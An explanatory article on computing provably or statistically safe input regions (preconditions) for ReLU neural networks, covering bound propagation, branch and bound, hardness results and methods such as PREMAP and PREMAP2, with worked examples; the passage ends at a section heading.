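# Statistically guaranteed preconditions for deep neural networks

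## What is a precondition of a neural network?

A precondition of a neural network is a set of inputs on which the network's output meets a stated requirement. For a network that helps an aircraft avoid collisions, a precondition might be a set of flight situations in which the network never outputs a turn towards the other aircraft. *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two uses for these sets. While a system is running, a monitor can check whether each input is in the set and keep the network from acting on inputs outside it. Before deployment, engineers who have trained several similar networks can choose between them by comparing how much of the input space each one handles correctly.

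### Networks and properties

A trained network is a fixed function f that takes n numbers and returns m numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of ReLU layers is piecewise linear, which means that its input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions and a single linear formula gives the output within each region.

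A property, or postcondition, is a condition on the network's output. Liu and colleagues write properties as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks take five numbers describing the positions and velocities of the aircraft and an intruder. Each network returns one score for each of five possible advisories (no action, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, mapped the advisories of one such network against the intruder's position. They found a band of positions, behind and to the left of the aircraft, where the network advised a weak left turn, towards the intruder. The property "the advisory is not weak left" holds whenever at least one of the other four scores is lower than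 the weak-left score, so it can be written as four inequalities joined by "or".

The second example is a classifier. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a small network with 20 ReLUs that assigns a position in a 2 × 2 square to one of four parking lots, one in each quadrant. The network returns four scores, y1 to y4, and the highest score determines the lot. "The answer is lot 1" means y1 ≥ y2, y1 ≥ y3 and y1 ≥ y4.

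Neither property means much until the set of inputs is specified. Sotoudeh and Thakur imagine a network that predicts cancer risk from age and family history. It will produce a prediction even for a 1,000-year-old patient, 110% of whose close relatives have died of cancer. The input domain, a bounded box with one interval per input, excludes such cases.

### Preconditions in program logic

The term predates neural network verification. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare introduced the notation P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before a program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R is the postcondition. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) applies this form to neural networks and gives the example of a program that computes r = x + 1, with "x ≤ 0.1" as P and "r ≤ 1" as R. The claim is false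 because x = 0.1 satisfies P but gives r = 1.1. Such an input is called a counterexample. Changing the precondition to "x ≤ −3" makes the claim true but excludes other inputs that satisfy the postcondition, such as x = −1. The precondition "x ≤ 0" includes exactly the inputs for which the postcondition holds.

Hoare's preconditions only had to be sufficient for the right result, but *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) defines the weakest precondition as the condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A weaker condition demands less and so admits more inputs. Dijkstra also required that the program finish, which a network without loops always does. One of Hoare's rules, which matters for everything that follows, is that any assertion that implies a precondition is itself a precondition. In terms of sets, every subset of a safe set is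 safe. Researchers have since applied Dijkstra's reasoning to neural networks in more than one form, including the "data preconditions" of *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024).

### The exact precondition, worked out by hand

The exact precondition of a network is the set of all inputs in the domain whose outputs satisfy the property. Mathematicians call this set the preimage of the permitted outputs, and Sotoudeh and Thakur use Dijkstra's term, "weakest precondition". Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) call the task of computing it AllDNN-Verification in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*.

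A network with two inputs and one ReLU is small enough to solve on paper. Let x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and let

f(x1, x2) = 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

The property is f ≥ 0. The ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, which leaves two cases.

- If x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the ReLU returns 0 and f = 0.5. Every such input is safe.
- If x1 + x2 > 1, the ReLU returns x1 + x2 − 1 and f = 1.5 − x1 − x2. Such an input is safe exactly when x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5.

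Together, the two cases give the exact precondition x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5. On the unit square, this cuts off the corner near (1, 1), a right triangle with two sides of length 0.5 and area 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125. This leaves a pentagon of area 0.875.

The same method works, in principle, for any ReLU network. We choose whether each ReLU passes its input or returns zero, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat this for every combination of choices. Together, the solutions always form a finite union of polytopes (flat-sided shapes). Sotoudeh and Thakur computed such exact sets for two-dimensional slices of the ACAS Xu input space in seconds.

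Beyond slices and small networks, the number of cases becomes unmanageable. A network with k ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations. That is about a million for the parking network and about 2 × 10^90 for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons by Liu and colleagues' count. Many combinations never occur, but Zhang and colleagues note that the number of linear regions still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

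An efficient way to compute a precondition exactly is unlikely to exist. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone who can list all the safe inputs can also count them, and that counting them is #P-hard. Listing them is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, a task for which nobody expects to find an efficient general method. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) still treats exact computation as infeasible in general and uses approximate methods.

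### Inner and outer approximations

An inner approximation lies within the exact precondition, so every input in it is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore call it a sufficient precondition. An outer approximation contains the whole exact precondition and possibly other inputs, so an input must be in it to be safe, but being in it does not guarantee safety.

In the two-input example, x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4 describes an inner approximation and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.6 an outer one. The point (0.8, 0.8) belongs to the outer set but violates the property, since f(0.8, 0.8) = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. So only membership in the inner set guarantees that an input is safe, though any input outside the outer set is certain to violate the property. A monitor that uses an inner approximation will reject some safe inputs but accept none that violate the property. Liu and colleagues set outer approximations aside because they include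 inputs that violate the property, which a monitor would then accept, even though it would reject no safe ones.

Outer approximations are useful when the set of interest is the dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues mention backward reachability, the problem of finding all states from which a controlled system can end up in some target region. If the target is a collision, the set should include every state that can lead there, and including a few safe states does no harm. The complement of an outer approximation of the dangerous inputs contains only safe inputs, so it is an inner approximation of the safe set. In the example, a violation needs x1 + x2 > 1.5, which requires both inputs to exceed 0.5. Removing the corner box where both exceed 0.5 therefore leaves an L-shaped region with no violations.

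### Checking a region and finding one

Ordinary verification checks whether the property holds for every input in a given region, in other words, whether the region is a sufficient precondition. Several kinds of algorithm can settle this by proof. Precondition synthesis starts with only the domain and the property, and has to find the region.

In the verification literature, "precondition" usually means an input region that the user supplies. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) defines a property as a precondition on the input paired with a postcondition on the output, and *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of a precondition that encodes "the robot is near an obstacle". In an ACAS Xu property from Albarghouthi's textbook, the precondition is that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own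 speed is at least 1145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. The postcondition is that the score for taking no action stays below 1500. A human expert chose the three input thresholds, whereas in synthesis the algorithm must find them. "Input domain" is a less confusing name for a region that the user supplies.

If a verifier answers yes for a region, the whole region is safe and can serve as a precondition. A no is much less informative, because a single unsafe point is enough to produce it. For the two-input network on the full unit square, the answer is no because f(1, 1) = −0.5, even though seven eighths of the square is safe. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues raise the same problem with comparing two networks. If both fail verification, one may have violations only in a tiny patch around a single counterexample while the other has them all over the domain, yet the verifier gives the same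 answer for both.

One remedy is to measure how much of the region is safe. Zhang and colleagues define a quantitative property that holds when at least a proportion p of the region's volume satisfies the condition on the output. The two-input network satisfies this property for every p up to 0.875. A proportion is enough for ranking networks but not for monitoring, which requires knowing where the safe inputs are.

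Local robustness, a much-studied verification problem, is the special case in which the region is a small ball around one input and the property is that the classification stays the same. In an example from Albarghouthi's textbook, the input is a greyscale image c with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the network is robust if every image that differs from c by at most 0.1 in each pixel receives the same label as c. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, this "ball" is a box centred on c. In the two-input network, the box that extends 0.05 in each direction around the point (0.7, 0.7) is barely safe, since its worst corner (0.75, 0.75) gives f = 0. The box that extends 0.1 in each direction is unsafe, and neither check covers the rest of the square.

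### Coverage, and the price of a simple description

The empty set is a sufficient precondition of every network, as Sotoudeh and Thakur observe, so being safe cannot be the only thing to ask of a precondition. It should also be large. Coverage measures this:

coverage = volume of the safe inputs found / volume of the exact precondition.

Coverage is measured against the volume of the safe inputs rather than the whole domain, so a bad network that is safe on only 1% of its domain can still have a precondition with 100% coverage. The exact volume of the safe inputs is normally unknown, so researchers estimate it by drawing random inputs from the domain and counting how many satisfy the property. Both Liu and colleagues and Marzari, Bicego and colleagues do this. A coverage figure is therefore usually an estimate, even when the region has been proved safe.

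Preconditions with higher coverage tend to be more complex. Polytopes can follow slanted boundaries, but they are hard for people to read in many dimensions. A box is a list of intervals, one for each input, which is partly why Liu and colleagues prefer boxes. For the two-input network, the exact precondition is a single polytope with five inequalities. The largest single box inside it is the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.75, with area 0.5625 and coverage of 64%. Two boxes can form the L-shaped region described earlier, with area 0.75 and coverage of 86%. Eleven boxes in an even staircase along the slanted edge reach just under 99%, but no finite number reaches 100%, because boxes have no slanted sides.

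With more inputs, the number of pieces can become a serious problem. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues criticise an earlier sampling method, from some of the same researchers, for producing so many small regions that the result was hard to interpret and, in the worst cases, the computer ran out of memory. They argue for compact descriptions because thousands of small regions are of little use to someone who wants to explain a network's behaviour or steer a system away from a risky region.

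### "Every input" and "all but a few"

So far, we have assumed that a precondition contains no violations. Methods that deliver proofs guarantee that every input in the region satisfies the property. Methods that test a region on random samples give a probabilistic guarantee instead, which Marzari, Bicego and colleagues state formally. The user picks a violation rate ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned region reaches the desired coverage and violations make up at most a fraction ε of its volume.

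With a violation rate of ε = 0.01, up to 1% of the region's volume may be unsafe. The confidence, 1 − δ, applies to the procedure that certifies the region. Random samples can miss violations in a region whose unsafe share exceeds ε, and the probability that this leads to a false certificate is at most δ. Once the procedure has returned a region, the claim about that region is either true or false, but the user does not know which.

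A region of this kind, a statistical precondition, need not be a subset of the exact precondition, so it is not a sufficient precondition in the strict sense, but it can be larger than one. For example, the box where x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 0.8 contains a small triangle of violations at its upper corner, with area 0.005 out of 0.64, a violation rate of about 0.8%. A sound verifier would not certify the whole box as safe, but at most 1% of it is unsafe. The safe part of the box covers 73% of the exact precondition, against 64% for the best box that is safe throughout. However, the violations are all in one corner, so a system whose inputs cluster near (0.8, 0.8) would encounter them far more than 1% of the time.

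## How is a region proved safe for every input in it?

A verifier can prove that a box is safe with a finite calculation, even though the box contains infinitely many inputs. It computes bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the box. If every output within the bounds satisfies the property, the box is a sufficient precondition.

### Interval propagation

The simplest bounds are intervals. We start with the interval of each input and work through the network layer by layer, giving each neuron an interval that contains every value it can take. For a weighted sum, we compute the lower bound from the lower ends of inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of inputs with negative weights, and we swap these ends to compute the upper bound. For a ReLU, we apply the function to both ends of the interval.

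Take the two-input network f = 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with the property f ≥ 0, and the box where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.75.

- The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies in [−1, 0.5].
- The ReLU's output lies in [0, 0.5].
- The network's output f lies in [0, 0.5], so the box is safe.

If the box extends to 0.8 instead, the interval for f becomes [−0.1, 0.5]. This box contains a violation, at (0.8, 0.8), but a negative lower end alone does not prove that, because the interval can be much wider than the true range of outputs.

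Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are wider than a network's true output range. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. But for x in [0, 1], each ReLU has the interval [0, 1], and subtracting one interval from the other gives [−1, 1]. This includes the case where the first ReLU is 0 and the second is 1, which is impossible because both depend on the same x. Neurons in real networks also share inputs, so the error tends to grow from layer to layer.

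### Linear bounds

CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, bound each neuron by linear functions of other neurons instead of by fixed numbers. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u.

- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is inactive and its output is exactly 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active and its output is exactly z.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and two straight lines enclose it: αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

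The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1, so an optimiser can look for the α that gives the best result.

We bound the output by working backwards through the network. We first write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. For a lower bound, we replace each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. We then write the input to each of these ReLUs as a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLUs, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the output in the region. Its minimum over a box is easy to find, because we can separately choose the end of each input's interval that gives the lower value.

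For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [0, 1], both ReLUs are active and equal x, so the difference is exactly 0. On [−1, 1] both are unstable, and the lower bound is αx − (x + 1)/2. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives −0.5, which is tighter than the −1 from intervals but still below the true value of 0.

The method first computes l and u for every ReLU by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. A smaller input region narrows the range from l to u, so some unstable neurons become active or inactive.

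### Branch and bound

When the bounds are inconclusive for a region, a verifier can split it into smaller pieces and try again. Suppose we want to prove that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) ≥ −0.1 for every x in [−1, 1]. The linear bound over the whole region is −0.5, which is too low to prove this. If we split the region at x = 0, both ReLUs are inactive on the left and active on the right, so the linear bound is exactly 0 on each side and the proof is complete.

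With intervals, the left half is just as easy, but on the right half a piece of width w gives the interval [−w, w], so we would need ten pieces of width 0.1. Intervals take less computation per piece but require more pieces, and the number of pieces can multiply with each additional input.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of undecided pieces. It removes a piece if the bounds prove it safe, stops if it finds an actual counterexample, and otherwise splits the piece and puts both parts back on the list. It can split an input's interval, as we did above, or it can split on a neuron, treating z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases, in each of which that neuron's ReLU is exactly linear. Either kind of split can produce exponentially many pieces, since halving each of d inputs produces 2^d boxes and splitting on k neurons produces up to 2^k cases.

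A verifier is sound if it never declares a region safe when the region contains a violation. It is complete if it always decides eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. Splitting on neurons makes the method complete, because once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear on each piece and linear programming can decide whether that piece is safe. Soundness here assumes exact arithmetic and a verifier without bugs.

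### Why no known method is always fast

The exponential number of pieces reflects the difficulty of the problem itself. We can see this by turning 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three different variables, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

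Each variable becomes an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The network's output g is a sum of penalties:

- Each clause adds ReLU(1 − the sum of its three terms). This is 1 if all three terms are 0, and it is 0 if at least one of them is 1.
- Each input adds x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, g = 0 at that input. Suppose no assignment does. Take any point in the box, round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let δ be the total distance moved. At the rounded point, some clause has three zeros and a penalty of 1. Moving back to the original point lowers this penalty by at most δ, while the distance penalties add exactly δ, so g ≥ 1 at the original point. Thus g ≥ 1 holds on the whole box exactly when the formula has no solution, and a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network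 would also solve 3-SAT fast.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as the reason researchers use linear bounds. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every problem of this kind in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Counting violations is harder still. At the corners of the box in our construction, where every input is 0 or 1, g is the number of unsatisfied clauses. The corners that violate g ≥ 1 are therefore exactly the formula's solutions, and counting them is #P-hard. Listing all the safe regions is also #P-hard.

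These results describe the worst case over all networks. Verification can be quick in practice when the region is small enough that most neurons stay either active or inactive throughout it. Verifying a whole precondition, though, means either using a small network or settling for an incomplete answer.

### Exact preconditions and grids

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, SyReNN, stays exact by limiting the number of dimensions. It follows a two-dimensional slice of the input space through the network and divides it wherever a ReLU switches between active and inactive. For the two-input network, the slice is the unit square, and the only dividing line is x1 + x2 = 1. In the lower triangle, f is 0.5 at all three corners, so the whole triangle is safe. In the upper triangle, f is 0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −0.5 at (1, 1). Since f is linear there, it reaches 0 halfway along the two edges that meet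 at (1, 1). Removing the corner beyond those two points leaves the exact precondition. For ACAS Xu, such slices cover only a thin part of the five-dimensional input space.

Matoba and Fleuret's exact method computes the precondition for the whole input domain. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the parking network, where it took about 53 minutes per parking lot and returned between 7 and 20 polytopes. They also ran it on VCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses nine networks, each with 21 hidden neurons, to advise pilots on vertical manoeuvres. There it took 106 minutes and returned 131 polytopes on average. The method could not handle their next benchmarks, which have 128 or more hidden neurons.

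A verifier such as DeepPoly can also produce a precondition without any exact calculation. We cut the domain into a grid, check each cell and keep the cells that pass. On the two-input network, a 10 × 10 grid gives 85 safe cells and a coverage of 97%. At the same resolution, five inputs would take 100,000 checks and eight would take 100 million. The grid also discards the whole of any cell that fails, even though the linear bound may still show that part of it is safe.

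### PREMAP's loop

PREMAP uses those partial results. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduced the method for inner approximations, and the later version by Zhang and colleagues added outer approximations and better ways of splitting. PREMAP requires a property made of linear inequalities joined by "and". For a property with "or", we can run it once for each alternative and combine the results, since an input that satisfies one alternative is safe.

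**Bound.** PREMAP computes a linear lower bound for each inequality in the property. On the unit square, the ReLU in the two-input network is unstable with l = −1 and u = 1, and its upper line is (x1 + x2)/2. This gives

f ≥ 0.5 − (x1 + x2)/2.

The bound is −0.5 at (1, 1), so it does not prove the whole square safe. But it is non-negative wherever x1 + x2 ≤ 1, so that triangle is a sufficient precondition, with a coverage of 57%. When there are several inequalities, PREMAP keeps the region where all the lower bounds are non-negative, which is always a polytope.

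**Optimise.** PREMAP adjusts the slopes α to increase the volume of the polytope, whereas an ordinary verifier adjusts them to raise the bound at its worst point. PREMAP estimates the volume by counting how many random points fall inside the polytope. This count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and PREMAP replaces it with a smooth score that also rises as points outside the polytope get closer to it.

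The effect of α is easiest to see in an outer approximation, where PREMAP uses upper bounds and shrinks the polytope. For the two-input network, the upper bound is f ≤ 0.5 − α(x1 + x2 − 1). This bound excludes no point of the square when α = 0.5, but raising α to 1 excludes every point with x1 + x2 > 1.5 and leaves the exact precondition.

PREMAP next splits the piece whose polytope misses the largest estimated volume of safe inputs. It tries cutting each input's interval in half and keeps the cut with the best score. If it first cuts x1 at 0.5, the bounds prove the whole left half safe, along with the part of the right half where x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25, and coverage rises to 86%. All of the missing area is in the right half, so PREMAP splits that next. Cutting x1 at 0.75 would raise the proved area there from 0.25 to 0.30. Cutting x2 at 0.5 raises it to 0.375, which completes the exact precondition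 with three polytopes.

Splitting on the neuron would have taken one step, since f is linear on each side of x1 + x2 = 1. PREMAP offers this kind of split for networks with many inputs. It picks an unstable neuron that divides the random points as evenly as possible. The bounds for other neurons do not automatically include the new constraint, so PREMAP adds it to the calculation with a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that it optimises along with α.

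The loop repeats until the estimated coverage reaches a target or the number of splits reaches a limit. If we stop it early, the polytopes found so far are still safe.

PREMAP uses random points to guide its search, but not to prove safety. A bad sample can make it split the wrong piece or misjudge the coverage, but cannot make it accept an unsafe polytope as safe. For the task of showing that at least a proportion p of a region is safe, Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound with either kind of split, and complete when it splits on neurons. However, the pseudocode compares p with an estimated volume. Unless the volume of each polytope is computed exactly, sampling error can affect the claim about the proportion, though not the claim that the polytopes are safe.

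### What PREMAP achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on the parking and VCAS networks, three reinforcement learning controllers and a handwritten digit classifier. The controllers balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole), land a spacecraft (Lunarlander) and steer an aircraft back into formation (Dubinsrejoin). For the controllers, the table gives the largest input region tested in the main experiment. For the digits, the region contains every image that differs from a given image by at most 0.09 in each pixel.

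| Network | Inputs that vary | Hidden layers | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average) | 2 | 1 × 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| VCAS (average) | 3 | 1 × 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digits | 784 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

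The coverage column mostly reflects the targets, which were 90% for parking and VCAS and 75% for the others. The time and number of polytopes needed to reach those targets are more informative. On the parking network, PREMAP left out about 5% of the safe inputs and ran almost 3,000 times faster than the exact method. On Dubinsrejoin, 75% coverage took 677 polytopes, and the number needed rose steeply as the target approached 100%.

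The digit classifier shows what neuron splitting and the Lagrange multipliers contribute. Without the multipliers, PREMAP covered only 16.5% of the safe images in the same region after 507 seconds. Patch attacks, in which a small rectangle of pixels can take any values, were harder. With a 4 × 4 patch at the centre of the image, coverage was 43% after 514 seconds.

Invprop, a method by Kotha and colleagues, computes outer approximations by using the property to tighten the bounds inside the network. It was slightly better than PREMAP at outer approximations for the parking network, but a newer version of Invprop did worse than PREMAP on the controllers. In a separate comparison on an inner approximation for Dubinsrejoin, it reached 44% coverage in 361 seconds, while PREMAP reached 77% in 13 seconds.

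Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that had won the field's annual competition. On one Cartpole region, α,β-CROWN correctly found that the property does not hold, and PREMAP returned two polytopes that covered 95% of the safe inputs. On a region of digit images with a radius of 0.04, α,β-CROWN had not reached a result after 267 seconds, whereas PREMAP covered an estimated 100% of the region in 3 seconds. That estimate does not prove that the property holds throughout the region, because random points can easily miss a tiny uncovered part that could contain a counterexample.

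### PREMAP2

Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, have far more ReLUs than the networks above. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) adapts PREMAP to them. The resulting method, PREMAP2, keeps PREMAP's loop but changes how it splits, samples and updates its bounds.

The original rule chooses a neuron by how evenly it divides the random points, without considering how much the bounds will improve. Björklund and colleagues tested ten scoring rules in many combinations and settled on a mix of four, all of which measure how loose a neuron's linear bounds are. One is the gap between the ReLU and its upper line at z = 0, which equals −l·u/(u − l). For the ReLU in the two-input network, this gap is 0.5 on the unit square.

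PREMAP draws its random points once, and each split divides them between the new pieces, so after ten even splits a piece has about a thousandth of them. PREMAP2 draws new points whenever a piece has too few. At first it samples from the whole domain and discards points outside the piece. When almost all fall outside, it switches to hit-and-run sampling, which starts at a point inside a polytope, picks a random line through it and jumps to a random position along that line.

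Reverse bound propagation tightens the bounds in the layers before a split neuron. Suppose both inputs of our network lie between 0 and 0.75, and we split on the ReLU. In the piece where x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0, x1 must be at least 0.25, because x2 cannot exceed 0.75. The same holds for x2, so the box around this piece shrinks to inputs between 0.25 and 0.75. PREMAP2 applies this reasoning to hidden layers as well as to inputs, and then updates the bounds in the layers that follow.

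PREMAP2 also takes shortcuts, such as skipping the compute-heavy optimisation on pieces that contain no sampled safe inputs, where it would do little to improve an inner approximation. When Björklund and colleagues switched the changes off one at a time, they found that the scoring rules mattered most, followed by the shortcuts. Tightening the bounds had only a minor effect, and they suggest turning it off for larger networks, where the extra computation can cancel the benefit.

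Their main test used traffic signs. Each colour image has 32 × 32 pixels, and a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels at a random position could take any values, so only 27 to 108 of the 3,072 inputs vary. The fully connected network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons, and the convolutional one has 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer. The target was 90% coverage within ten minutes on one graphics card. For the comparison, they added convolutional support to the original PREMAP and included ProbSpec, a method by Boetius and colleagues that splits only on inputs.

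| Inner approximations that reached 90% coverage | PREMAP2 | PREMAP | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, all cases | 85% | 50% | 29% |
| Fully connected, hard cases | 79% | 32% | 4% |
| Convolutional, all cases | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| Convolutional, hard cases | 68% | 30% | 5% |

The hard cases, those in which at least one method had to split, are the fairer test because the remaining cases need only a single round of bounds.

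On the controllers, PREMAP2's improvement over PREMAP is less clear than it looks, because Björklund and colleagues ran both versions with neuron splitting, and PREMAP performs much better on these networks when it splits on inputs. With neuron splitting, PREMAP reached 27% coverage on Cartpole in ten minutes, while PREMAP2 reached 78% in 21 seconds. With input splitting, PREMAP had already reached 75% on Cartpole in 31 seconds in an earlier experiment. For one Dubinsrejoin region, PREMAP with input splitting reached 75% in about three minutes, while PREMAP2 with neuron splitting stopped at 47% after ten minutes. The two experiments used different hardware, but they suggest that for networks with few inputs, the choice of what to split matters at least as much as PREMAP2's other changes.

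PREMAP2 also reports confidence intervals for its volume estimates. With 2,000 points per piece, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most tasks. Users can also weight some inputs, such as realistic patches, more heavily when measuring coverage. Neither addition changes which inputs PREMAP2 has proved safe.

### Faster bound computation

All of these methods spend much of their time computing bounds for the same network on one small region after another. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) speed up each of these computations in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. Abstract interpretation is any analysis that passes a description of many values at once, such as an interval or a pair of linear bounds, through a program or network.

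Their system, Scepter, uses the fact that much of the work depends only on the network's architecture. In a convolutional layer, for example, each neuron depends on a small window of the previous layer, so most coefficients in a linear bound are zero, and the positions of the zeros are the same for every input region. Existing tools recompute these patterns on every run, which often leaves the graphics card idle. Scepter computes them once, generates a program for that architecture and reuses it for any weights and any region. In exact arithmetic, the bounds are identical to those of the original method.

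On graphics cards, Scepter ran DeepPoly on average 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA (a standard library for linear bounds), 6.6 times as fast as GPUPoly and 22 times as fast as IVAN. It also completed DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. No competing DeepPoly implementation completed a network larger than about 968,000 neurons. Completing the analysis produces bounds, but they may be too loose to prove a useful property, and running DeepPoly faster does not tighten them.

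A faster verifier can make up for looser bounds when it splits the input region. Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure with Scepter and with auto_LiRPA on 80 verification problems, with a limit of 25 seconds per problem. Scepter solved all 80 and auto_LiRPA solved 12. On another set of 36 problems, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32, although Scepter was 3.4 times as fast on the problems that both solved. These were yes-or-no questions about given regions. A search for preconditions repeats the same kind of calculation, so it could also benefit from the speed. However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of splits per piece, so a constant speed-up allows only a few more splits.

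## Why are preconditions written as boxes, and how are the boxes found?

PREMAP describes the safe inputs with polytopes. Many other methods use boxes, which usually fit the safe set less closely but are easier to read, test and sample from.

### What boxes make easy

A box gives each input its own interval, such as "x1 is between 0 and 0.7, and x2 is between 0 and 0.6", so an engineer can compare each interval directly with the range of a sensor. A polytope can have constraints that combine inputs, which a reader cannot check one coordinate at a time. For example, Zhang and colleagues derive the inequality −4.12x1 + x2 + 2.98 ≥ 0 as one side of a polytope for one lot of the parking network, and the values it allows for x1 depend on x2.

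Testing whether an input lies in a box takes two comparisons per input feature, or ten for ACAS Xu, which has five features. Testing a single polytope inequality over five features takes five multiplications, and a polytope has several inequalities. Both tests are fast for one box or polytope, but a monitor may have to check hundreds of them for every input.

The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, and we can draw a uniformly random point from it by drawing each coordinate separately. For a polytope, finding the exact volume takes a lot of computation, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and random points are harder to draw. PREMAP2 at first draws points from a surrounding box and keeps those inside the polytope, which can mean rejecting almost all of them. For example, if the polytope consists of all points whose n non-negative coordinates add up to at most 1, on average only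 one point in n! falls inside it, or 1 in 120 for five inputs and 1 in 3.6 million for ten. Easy sampling matters most for methods that test a region on random points instead of proving it safe.

Boxes are also the usual input to a verifier. Many verifiers read VNN-LIB, a file format for verification queries that is used in the field's annual competition. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical query, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each input and then a condition on the outputs. The language also allows other arithmetic constraints, so a user can describe a slanted region, but a particular verifier may not accept it. The announcement *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* includes standard subsets of the language that different verifiers may support.

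### The cost of slanted boundaries

In most networks, the boundary of the safe set is slanted relative to the sides of a box almost everywhere. The boundary is flat within each linear region, but it is parallel to a side of the box only if the output there depends on a single input, which is rare in a trained network.

In the two-input network, the best single box covers 64.3% of the safe area. Adding the two boxes that form the L-shaped region, one with x1 up to 1 and x2 up to 0.5 and the other with x1 up to 0.5 and x2 up to 1, raises coverage to 92.9%. The three boxes have areas of 0.5625, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to more than the area of the whole square because the boxes overlap, and their union has an area of 0.8125. PREMAP's polytopes never overlap, so the volume of their union is the sum of their volumes.

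The three boxes form a staircase, and the inputs they miss lie in two triangles between the steps and the slanted edge. Each further box adds a step. With k ≥ 2 boxes, the best arrangement spaces their corners evenly along the edge and leaves k − 1 equal triangles with a total area of 0.125/(k − 1). Halving the missing area therefore takes about twice as many boxes. Reaching 99% coverage takes 16 boxes, and reaching 99.9% takes 144.

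The number of boxes needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. If a boundary slants across all n inputs, halving the missing volume takes about 2^(n − 1) times as many boxes, or 16 times as many for five inputs. A single box also covers less as n grows. In the region where n non-negative inputs add up to at most 1, the largest box has sides of length 1/n and covers n!/n^n of the volume. This is 50% for two inputs and 3.8% for five, whereas one polytope covers the whole region.

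The number of polytopes can also grow large, because the boundary of the safe set bends wherever a ReLU switches. PREMAP, for example, produces 677 on Dubinsrejoin. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues report 66 pieces for PREMAP on Cartpole and 22 for their own sampling method at similar coverage, and they describe both results as unions of boxes. But PREMAP's pieces are polytopes, and the 22 boxes may contain a few violations, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

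### How PreBoxes guesses and checks

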